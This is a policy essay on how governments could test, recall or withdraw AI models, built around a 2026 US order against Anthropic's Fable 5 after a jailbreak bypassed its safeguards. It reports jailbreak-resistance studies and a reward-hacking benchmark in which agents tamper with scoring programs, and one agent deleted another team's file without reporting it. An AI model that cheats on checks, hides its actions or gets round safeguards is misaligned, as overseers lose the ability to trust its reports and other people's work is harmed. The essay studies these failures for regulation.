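Anthropic ran two comparisons based on Amazon's report. In the first, it checked whether other models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and it named three that could: its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In the second, it asked eight models to write the code showing how to exploit one of those vulnerabilities, and all eight succeeded. Five were its own (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8), two were OpenAI's (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5), and the last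 was Kimi K2.7.

The test covered models from only two outside developers, neither of them Google or xAI. But Anthropic needed only one publicly available rival model to show that Amazon's researchers gained nothing. The small sample matters more for the claim that every developer's safeguards have the same weakness, which the test hardly addresses. If GPT-5.5 finds a vulnerability when a user simply asks, OpenAI has chosen to allow the request, so its safeguards have not failed. Anthropic also describes the work in Amazon's report as routine defence.

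Anthropic reports that the other models could do the tasks, but not how many attempts they needed. A model that succeeds once in 50 tries is less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds every time. The testers also knew what they were looking for, so they may have steered the models towards it, even unintentionally. And since the vulnerabilities were already public, some models' training data may have included them. The result is still plausible because the tasks were easy, but these problems could make the other models look closer to Fable 5 than they were.

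There is little independent confirmation that other developers' models share the flaw. CAISI's researchers praised Fable 5's safeguards, but that is not evidence of whether other models matched its results. Katie Moussouris assessed the contents of Amazon's report but did not repeat the work on other models. CAISI could probably have repeated it in a day or two, since it involved only a few tasks and eight models, all but one from American companies. Its answer would have been more credible than Anthropic's.

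### The same flaw in different degrees

Nearly every comparison of leading models finds that all of them have the flaw under test, but the rates vary widely. Computer Weekly reported that the UK's AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Davies, an AISI researcher, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours in six months, and that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Scores on capability tests explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so a regulator has to test a model's resistance directly rather than infer it from the model's capability.

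Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, included a more recent comparison in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. In a public contest in November, people tried to break 24 models without knowing which was which. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts on the most resistant, GPT-6.1 Terra, and in 11.4% on the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of breaking Nemotron within six attempts and Terra within 231. A casual user would give up long before 231 attempts, but a program could send that many prompts in minutes, so Terra's greater resistance protects much better against casual misuse than against a determined attacker.

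Successive models from one developer can differ as much as models from different developers. 0DIN, which collects jailbreaks from outside researchers, found that 130 techniques in its catalogue worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The government's order cut the Fable 5 tests short, so 11 is probably too low. Old techniques also make a new model look more resistant than it is, because its developer has had time to train against them. Even so, the counts don't fit well with the idea that Fable 5 was unusually easy to break.

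Gray Swan's best-known results concern reward hacking, which can occur without an attacker. Its benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

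| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Google's two models in the table also differ more from each other than Gemini 4 Neon does from any OpenAI or Anthropic model listed, so a regulator should compare individual models rather than companies.

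Small differences between scores mean little. The plausible range for Opus 5.5's score is 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not be better than Gemini 4 Neon, but the gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large for this uncertainty to explain. The benchmark also counts every cheating run equally, whether the agent took a harmless shortcut or destroyed someone's work. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. It sells private evaluations to developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

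How models rank on one flaw is also a poor guide to how they rank on another. When Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in a document or web page could hijack an agent, Google's newest models were among the most resistant.

Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it checked had tried to cheat on its hacking tests, and found no clear trend as models became more capable. Its AI monitor misses some cases, so its rates are minimums. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks and found that 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs.

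Instructions also affected how often models cheated. Kouremetis's strictest warning cut the average rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some warnings made four of the models cheat more. A developer could choose instructions that suited its own model, so a regulator would need to set them in advance.

### Mistakes that models have in common

Different developers' models make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Switching to another developer's model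 may therefore not avoid an error.

Shared mistakes can also distort the tests themselves, because testers often use AI models to judge whether an answer was harmful. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges will both accept something false. If p₁ and p₂ are the judges' separate error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is:

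p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose that two AI judges each overlook 10% of harmful answers. If their errors were independent, both would overlook the same answer 1% of the time. Using one method of reading models' internal states, the researchers estimated correlations of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Those correlations would raise the rate to 4.2% for the same family and 3.3% for different families. Choosing judges from different developers therefore helps only a little, and the benefit in the researchers' data was small and inconsistent. They tested open-weight models on true and false statements, so the figures for judging harm could differ. A regulator should still have people grade a sample of the answers, especially when it suspects an industry-wide flaw, because the AI judges may share it.

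### One maker's implants

Breast implants with a textured (roughened) surface are associated with anaplastic large cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of the immune system. The FDA identified the possible link in 2011, then warned patients and monitored reports for years. In July 2019 it asked one maker, Allergan, to recall its BIOCELL textured implants. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) described this as a reversal that followed the lead of other countries.

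By then the FDA knew of 573 cases worldwide, 481 of them in patients with Allergan implants. It also knew of 33 deaths, and in 12 of the 13 where it could identify the implant's maker, the maker was Allergan. The largest seller would have the most cases even if every implant were equally dangerous, so the FDA compared rates. It estimated the risk with Allergan's BIOCELL implants at about six times the risk with other makers' textured implants sold in the United States. It left the other makers' implants on sale, but asked every maker for quarterly reports on adverse events.

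The FDA was still investigating whether the danger was limited to some textured models, and nobody knew who had made the implants in 20 of the deaths. But even if rivals had made all of those implants, Allergan would still have accounted for most of the known cases. The FDA's count had also risen by 116 cases and 24 deaths since its previous update that year.

Comparing BIOCELL with rival implants helped predict what the recall would achieve. Patients who would have received a BIOCELL implant could instead receive a smooth one, or another textured one with about a sixth of the risk. The FDA did not advise women without symptoms to have their implants removed, because surgery has its own risks.

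A ratio between two models' failure rates is a strong argument for a recall only when the failures are serious. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon in Gray Swan's tests, a larger ratio than the FDA had for BIOCELL, but it would be a much weaker basis for a recall. The FDA counted cancers in patients, while Gray Swan counted simulated runs in which some of the cheating would have harmed nobody.

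### Relative and absolute tests

A relative test measures whether a model is more dangerous than its rivals. Biases in the testing often cancel out in this comparison. Gray Swan's scenarios may produce far more cheating than ordinary work would, but if they do so for every model, the ranking can still be right. A relative test also protects users from losing a product when withdrawing it would achieve nothing because attackers could use another.

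A test that compares a model with its rivals does not count a danger they all share. Anthropic's draft severity scale has this problem because it gives zero to a jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools, including rival models, can already do. If five developers sold equally dangerous models, each could argue against a recall by saying that the other four were just as dangerous.

An absolute test compares each model with a fixed limit, as the FDA did with NDMA in medicines. The limit could apply to the harm a model adds beyond what attackers could do without any of the models under review. Suppose a regulator is reviewing five models and can estimate how many successful attacks a year each would add if it were the only one on sale. Suppose also that attackers always use the most helpful model available. In this example, a model fails the relative test if it adds at least three times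 as many attacks as its rivals, and the absolute test if it adds more than 100 a year.

| Case | Model A adds | Each rival adds | Relative test | Absolute test | Attacks prevented by withdrawing A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | 300 | 300 | Passes | Fails | 0 |
| One dangerous model | 300 | 50 | Fails | Fails | 250 |
| Small difference | 30 | 5 | Fails | Passes | 25 |

A regulator using only the relative test would ignore the shared danger, the worst of the three situations, and might recall a model in the last situation, where the harm is small. A regulator using only the absolute test would find the shared danger but might withdraw only model A, which would prevent no attacks. Withdrawing all five models would prevent 300 attacks.

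The relative test also becomes weaker over time. Suppose attackers manage 100 attacks a year and a regulator accepts any new model that raises the current total by no more than 15%. The first release can raise the total to 115. The regulator then judges the second against 115, so it can raise the total to about 132. After ten releases, each within the limit, the total could be about 405, four times the original number.

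Anthropic considers the moving baseline a feature of its scale, and explains that the score of its hypothetical Log4Shell jailbreak drops to zero over time because "the baseline moved". That is right for Log4Shell, which defenders have had years to fix. But a baseline can also move because rival models have become just as good at attacking. The score then still falls to zero, even though the danger has grown.

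The same baseline affects what Fable 5 blocks. Anthropic wants its classifiers to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, so the classifiers will have less to block as rivals improve. Anthropic argues that once several models can find a vulnerability, finding it helps defenders, who can fix it, more than it helps attackers. This is plausible for software whose owners install fixes promptly, but less convincing for a hospital or water company that takes months to do so.

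The main objection to an absolute test is that nobody can estimate with much confidence how many attacks a model adds. A very strict limit would also catch every leading model, the outcome Anthropic warned about in June. If one of the five models in the example were open-weight, attackers could keep using their copies of it, so withdrawing the other four would prevent no attacks.

The regulator can reduce this last problem by limiting the baseline to what would remain available if it acted against every model it could reach, such as ordinary hacking tools and open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The baseline should leave out rival online models, because the regulator could restrict those too. Developers could then no longer defend their models by pointing to one another's, and the regulator would not claim credit for preventing attacks that would happen anyway. Each new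 open-weight model would still raise the baseline, and a recall could not reverse that.

A model that fails both tests is, like BIOCELL, a candidate for an individual recall. If every model fails the absolute test and none is much worse than the others, the regulator should impose the same requirement on all of them, as the FDA did when it required a warning on a whole class of painkillers. A model that is worse than its rivals but well within the absolute limit needs an ordinary correction, which its maker can usually make without taking the model offline.

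Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would pass both tests on the published evidence. Rival models matched the results, and one of them, Kimi K2.7, comes from a developer known for open-weight models. Attackers could therefore probably have done the same work even if every American developer had switched its models off. The government also made the broader claim that the bypass gave access to everything Mythos could do. That claim might have failed both tests, but nobody has published a test of it on harder tasks.

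The date of such a test would matter because the newest leading model often stands out from its rivals at first, as officials said of Mythos in June. If rivals catch up, the comparison will give a different result even though the model hasn't changed, so a regulator that has restricted one model would need to repeat the comparison every few months. The regulator should keep the absolute limit the same unless it publishes a reason for changing it, and a rival's new release would not be a good reason.

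## Who can order an AI model withdrawn, and by what procedure

A regulator with good test results still needs a legal power to act on them. In June 2026 no US law dealt specifically with withdrawing an AI model, so the Commerce Department relied on export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign adversaries. European Union law includes a power written for AI models, and Congress is considering several such powers.

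### The export-control letter

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing rules. To act faster, BIS can send an individual company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes the licence requirement immediately and without public comment. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

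Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce had never before used section 4817 against an AI model already on sale, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

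Lutnick named a legal category of danger but gave no facts showing that Fable 5 fell into it. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and said the requirement would last "until further notice" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg).

The order fits the first provision badly, because Section 744.22 is about the military intelligence services of particular countries and Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce some basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

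On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether his department had completed the interagency and public notice process that the second provision, section 4817, requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published their letter. A month later Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need one, S&P Global reported. That may be a good answer for section 744.22, which provides for such letters, but it is a weaker one for section 4817, which has its own process.

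### Whether using a model is an export

An export usually involves something crossing a border, but the regulations also recognise a "deemed export", which happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there. Giving a foreign engineer at Anthropic the ability to copy Fable 5's parameters plausibly counts as such a release. It is much less clear whether letting a customer send prompts, and nothing more, also counts.

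Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the customer probably has not received the model's technology, because a customer sees the model's answers but never its parameters, design or code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

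In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes this as a sign that members thought BIS lacked that authority. The evidence is modest, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has.

Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the regulations already cover a similar case. Object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, can be laboriously converted back into source code, yet giving it to a foreigner in the United States does not count as a deemed export.

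Rozenshtein considers the other reply, that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools, so an answer that helps a foreign spy build such a tool could qualify. This fits the government's stated fear much better than the distillation argument does, but it would justify controlling only the dangerous answers. To ban all foreign use of Fable 5 on this basis, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards could not block those answers, which would depend on how serious the bypass was.

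An order controlling only the parameters would have had a firmer legal basis, but it would not have affected ordinary users and would have kept foreign engineers at Anthropic from working on a repair. Lutnick's actual order also barred those engineers, but he exempted them two weeks later in the letter that let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again.

Under the present regulations, Commerce's claim that remote use is an export looks weak. Commerce could improve its position by changing the regulations openly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use an existing temporary category for newly controlled items and publish the technical characteristics that make a model subject to export controls. Developers would then know before release whether they needed a licence, and the same test would apply to all of them.

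### The customer who sued

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion claimed that it had instantly lost the tool central to its development work and could never recover its position in such a fast-moving market, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

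Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority, partly because no existing export classification covered AI models that customers use online. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects on free speech grounds. This choice of arguments reflects how hard these decisions are to challenge, since the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A challenger therefore has to show something more basic, such as that the department had no power to act or that it violated the Constitution.

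Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no court decided whether using a model is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that a federal agency could still shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Although she represented one side, her concern is valid because the controls lasted 18 days, too short for most lawsuits to reach a judgment, and Commerce can use the same theory again.

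Anthropic had the most to gain from a court ruling, but it needed Commerce's approval to get its models back, and it negotiated. Other developers are likely to make the same choice. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary arrangement for sharing new models with the government, a threat that makes the arrangement only partly voluntary.

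### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, as Fable 5 can. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on them. The Act provides for these steps:

1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a risk on the scale of the whole EU, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts. A formal alert from a panel of scientists can also prompt an evaluation.
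3. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model that poses such a risk offers to reduce it, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
4. Under Article 93 the Commission can request that the developer comply with its obligations, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

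The Act's definitions of recall and withdrawal differ from the ones used so far. A recall means getting an AI system back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A withdrawal means stopping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Blocking new customers from an online model would be a withdrawal, and switching it off for existing customers would be a recall. Anthropic did both in June. The Act defines these terms only for AI systems, the products that developers build on models, but Article 93 applies them to models without further explanation.

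Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, a request to withdraw or recall the model only has to be necessary and appropriate, as any request must be. A careful Commission would still evaluate the model first, since it would need the results to defend its decision in court.

The Commission has not yet used this power to remove a model, but it may soon consider doing so. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed the break-ins by their agents during security tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported in October. That argument is fairly strong for OpenAI's internal research model, which the company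 never meant to release, but weaker for Opus 4.7, which Anthropic was selling.

### State laws and federal bills

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws would give a regulator much of the evidence it needs for a recall, but they rely mainly on disclosure and fines. An attorney general seeking to take a model offline would probably have to ask a court for an injunction under another law, such as a consumer protection law.

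Three federal proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. None had become law by early December 2026.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it as a separate bill on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The original draft covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a small company could have released a dangerous model outside its rules. Under the draft, an event could count as a critical safety incident before anyone had been hurt, which would have given officials earlier warning. Trahan has since revised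 the bill, and the current version sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know in advance what would get its model blocked.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug makers must show that a product is safe before selling it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so it would help little against a flaw discovered soon after it passed.

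*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were also discussing a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a legal duty of care for AI companies. That draft would have overridden state AI laws, whereas the three proposals above would leave stronger state laws in place.

Anthropic has been circulating its own confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register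 with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

On the published evidence, the bypass of Fable 5 would not have come close to this threshold. It is also high by the standards of product safety, since NHTSA ordered the recall of DTN's air bag inflators after at least ten deaths. A dangerous jailbreak that nobody had yet used might also fail the "imminent" condition. The draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. That safeguard is incomplete because an evaluator who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Still, Congress can debate and change a written numerical threshold, and Commerce had no such threshold in June.

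The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. Under the accord, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Auditors might find a flaw sooner than the government would, but the commitments give no official legal power to withdraw a model.

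### How a car recall order works

NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which its investigators collect complaints and ask the maker for information. If the problem looks real, they open an engineering analysis, a more thorough investigation that may include tests. The agency can then publish an initial decision that a defect exists and give its reasons. The maker and members of the public can respond in writing and at a public meeting. NHTSA can make a final decision and order a recall only after they have had that chance.

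If the maker refuses, the case goes to a federal court, where the government has to prove the defect. The GM cases arose this way. While the case is pending, the government can require the maker to send owners a provisional notice of the alleged danger.

Makers start most recalls themselves, so the length of this procedure matters less than it seems. Even after an initial decision, the usual result is a voluntary recall or a settlement, according to Sidley. A maker that has seen the agency's evidence, and knows a judge will see it too, can estimate its chances and often gives in. Anthropic had no comparable way to judge the government's case.

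### Testing the June letter

The table compares the procedure in June with a vehicle recall order and with the EU's rules.

| Safeguard | Vehicle recall order | EU AI Act | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Published initial decision | Normally at least ten working days to respond | Calls on the same day |
| Evidence | Published reasons, open to reply | Written grounds for the decision | Verbal, according to Anthropic |
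| Chance to cure | Maker can recall voluntarily at any stage | Developer can offer binding commitments | Disputed |
| Conditions for lifting | Maker repairs or replaces the part | Commitments can close the case | None in the letter |
| Appeal | Federal court, with the burden on the government | EU courts | Narrow and untested |

Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, evidently the one by Amazon's researchers. But it did not have the government's own assessment, including any test results that went beyond Amazon's.

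Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem depends partly on the disputed calls of 12 June. Anthropic's side says the deadline was 90 minutes, which is far too short for a real repair. Training and testing the new classifier took until the end of the month, and the government rejected the first attempt. A reasonable deadline for this kind of flaw would have been a couple of weeks, with temporary restrictions in the meantime if the danger justified them.

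The conditions for lifting the order grew to cover more than the flaw. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick, in the letter ending the controls, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. By comparison, a carmaker that fixes a faulty wheel does not also have to promise cooperation on next year's models. Officials may have had good reasons to want such promises from every leading developer, but a general rule would have been a fairer way to get them than negotiating with one company while its product was offline.

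The regulations let a company appeal many BIS decisions, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs BIS. That was Kessler, who would have been reviewing a letter from his own superior. Because the Administrative Procedure Act was also unavailable, Anthropic had little prospect of an independent review.

### When there is no time for a hearing

The best defence of the June letter is that emergencies do not allow time for these steps. If thousands of people could use a model to attack hospitals, advance notice would give attackers a reason to hurry, and publishing the evidence might show them how to attack. A government that believed this about Fable 5 would have been right not to spend months on an engineering analysis.

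US drug law lets the government suspend a drug in an emergency and hold the hearing afterwards, as it did with phenformin. Congress did not allow the Secretary of Health and Human Services to delegate this decision. The drug must pose an imminent hazard, which FDA rules define as a danger that needs immediate correction and should not continue while a hearing takes place, even if nobody has been injured yet. In the EU, officials can also act before hearing the developer if the matter is urgent, but they must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

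Vehicle law is slower than drug law, even when the agency hurries. In the DTN case, NHTSA skipped the preliminary evaluation and allowed only 15 days for comments. But it had received the first injury reports in 2023, and its order came more than six months after the engineering analysis began. That would be too slow for a jailbreak that can spread in an afternoon, so drug law is the better template for AI recalls.

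An emergency justifies postponing the safeguards, but not abandoning them. Even if Commerce was right to have Fable 5 switched off that Friday evening, it could have given Anthropic written findings the following week, withholding only what would help an attacker, and shown classified material to its employees with security clearance. The four members of Congress made a similar allowance by offering to hear the department's reasons in a classified meeting.

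Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials within three days, and the public had Fable 5 back in under three weeks. Commerce could argue that a hearing would have been slower. But the outcome depended on the goodwill of the people who had issued the order, and a small developer without Anthropic's money and allies might have waited much longer.

A time limit on emergency suspensions of AI models would give officials less reason to act on a weak case, because they would soon have to defend it. When a US federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period for good cause. An emergency suspension could work the same way, lapsing unless the government presents its evidence to an independent judge or panel.

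### Models that nobody can switch off

All these powers assume that someone can turn the model off, but nobody can turn off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped export licensing because nobody can practically contain them after publication.

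A regulator could achieve a withdrawal, as the EU AI Act defines it, by making the developer and the main download sites remove the files. It could also order cloud companies within its jurisdiction to stop running the model for customers. These steps would keep the model from many casual users, but the regulator could not recall it from everyone who already had a copy. The developer could publish a corrected version, but the people most likely to misuse the old one would have no reason to replace it. Although NHTSA also cannot trace the DTN inflators already in cars, drivers who hear about them want them removed.

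A power to withdraw models could encourage businesses to use models that nobody can withdraw. *The First Recall* (adhix, 2026) predicted that businesses would move important work to open-weight models they run themselves, because no government order to a single provider could shut these down. This would be a sensible precaution for each business, but it would put that business's copy of the model beyond the reach of a later recall. Orders without clear grounds or procedure add to this incentive, because businesses can't predict when the next one will come.

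For open-weight models, the important decision comes before release. An approval requirement like the one in the MONITOR Act could stop a dangerous model while its developer still has the only copies, although it would not bind a foreign developer that publishes from abroad. The regulator would have to be stricter than with an online model, because it could not correct a mistaken approval later.

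## Choosing which developers to act against

A regulator that finds the same flaw in every leading AI model may still act against only one developer at first. The choice is arbitrary if the regulator has no safety-related reason for it, or would not apply the same reason to the next company in the same position. Acting against one company first is not unfair in itself, just as a speeding ticket is not unfair just because other drivers were speeding too. Companies have challenged such choices in US courts since the 1950s and have usually lost.

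### "Our competitors do it too"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, found that two companies, Moog Industries and C. E. Niehoff & Co., had broken the law on price discrimination by charging competing customers different prices, and ordered both to stop. If their competitors could continue the practice, Moog expected serious losses and Niehoff said it would go out of business. One appeals court refused to postpone Moog's order, and another postponed Niehoff's.

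In *Moog Industries, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court let both orders take effect. It reasoned that the FTC was better placed than a court to judge whether the companies belonged to one industry, whether the practice was widespread, how much harm a delay would do, and how to use its limited money and staff. A court should overturn such a choice only for a "patent abuse of discretion". Moog had also failed to raise the question with the FTC before going to court. In an FTC speech, *Equitable Treatment of Competitors*, Tait (1960) explained that the agency took this approach because it lacked the resources to investigate and try every competitor at once.

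Universal-Rundle, which made plumbing fixtures, brought better evidence nine years later. It gave discounts of about 10% on full truckloads, which some customers could not afford but some of their competitors could. The FTC ordered the company to stop charging competing customers different prices, though it did not ban truckload discounts outright. The company asked the FTC to investigate the whole industry before enforcing the order. It showed that its main competitors gave truckload discounts of about 18%, that it had less than 6% of the market, and that it had lost money for three years while those competitors made profits. An appeals court agreed that the order would sacrifice a small company for the benefit of its much larger competitors.

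The Supreme Court reversed that decision. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Universal-Rundle Corp*, Chief Justice Warren (1967) wrote that truckload discounts were illegal only if they harmed competition, and that the company had not shown that its rivals' discounts did. Even proof that every competitor was breaking the law in the same way would not necessarily have obliged the FTC to wait. But Warren also wrote that the FTC may not "arbitrarily destroy one of many law violators in an industry", though he did not say what would make such a choice arbitrary.

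A company did better when an agency was already dealing with all the competing products and treated them differently. In the 1990s, four products used tiny injected gas bubbles to make ultrasound images of the heart clearer. The FDA regulated three as drugs and the fourth, from Molecular Biosystems, as a medical device, which meant easier tests. DuPont Merck had to test its product's safety on more than 500 people and use human trials to prove its images were accurate, while Molecular Biosystems needed about 300 people for safety and could prove accuracy with a study on dogs.

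In *Bracco Diagnostics, Inc. v. Shalala* (1997), Judge Friedman found that the products were the same in every way that mattered and that the FDA had given no legitimate reason for treating them differently. The three companies were therefore likely to win under the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids arbitrary decisions. In this preliminary ruling, Friedman stopped the FDA from approving any of the four products until it had answered the companies' petitions for equal treatment. The FDA then decided to review all four as drugs, and the court lifted its ban, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA resumes review process for ultrasound contrast agents*.

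The FDA later took uniformity too far. In 2017 it told the maker of Vanilla SilQ, another contrast agent, that the product was a drug, on the grounds that all contrast agents must follow the same rules. RAPS's *Court Rules Against FDA's Finding* reports that a court disagreed. Vanilla SilQ does not interact chemically with the body, so it was legally a device, and the FDA had no discretion to treat it as a drug.

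Constitutional claims are harder to win. In United States v. Armstrong (1996), a group of Black defendants facing crack cocaine and firearms charges in the Los Angeles area said that federal prosecutors had chosen them because of their race. They showed that all 24 similar cases closed by the local federal public defender's office in 1991 had involved Black defendants. The Supreme Court held that this did not entitle them to see the prosecutors' files, because they had not shown that prosecutors had spared similar suspects of other races. To win, a defendant must prove both unequal treatment and a discriminatory motive. The Court set a demanding standard because it presumes that prosecutors act properly and doubts that judges can assess their priorities.

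Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000) is closer to a company's complaint because it did not involve discrimination based on race or membership in any other group. When Grace Olech asked an Illinois village to connect her home to the water supply, the village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for access, though it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. She said the village was taking revenge for an earlier lawsuit. The Supreme Court let her case proceed, holding that one person can sue if officials intentionally treat her differently from others in the same position without a rational basis. Officials can often meet that test because almost any sensible reason is enough.

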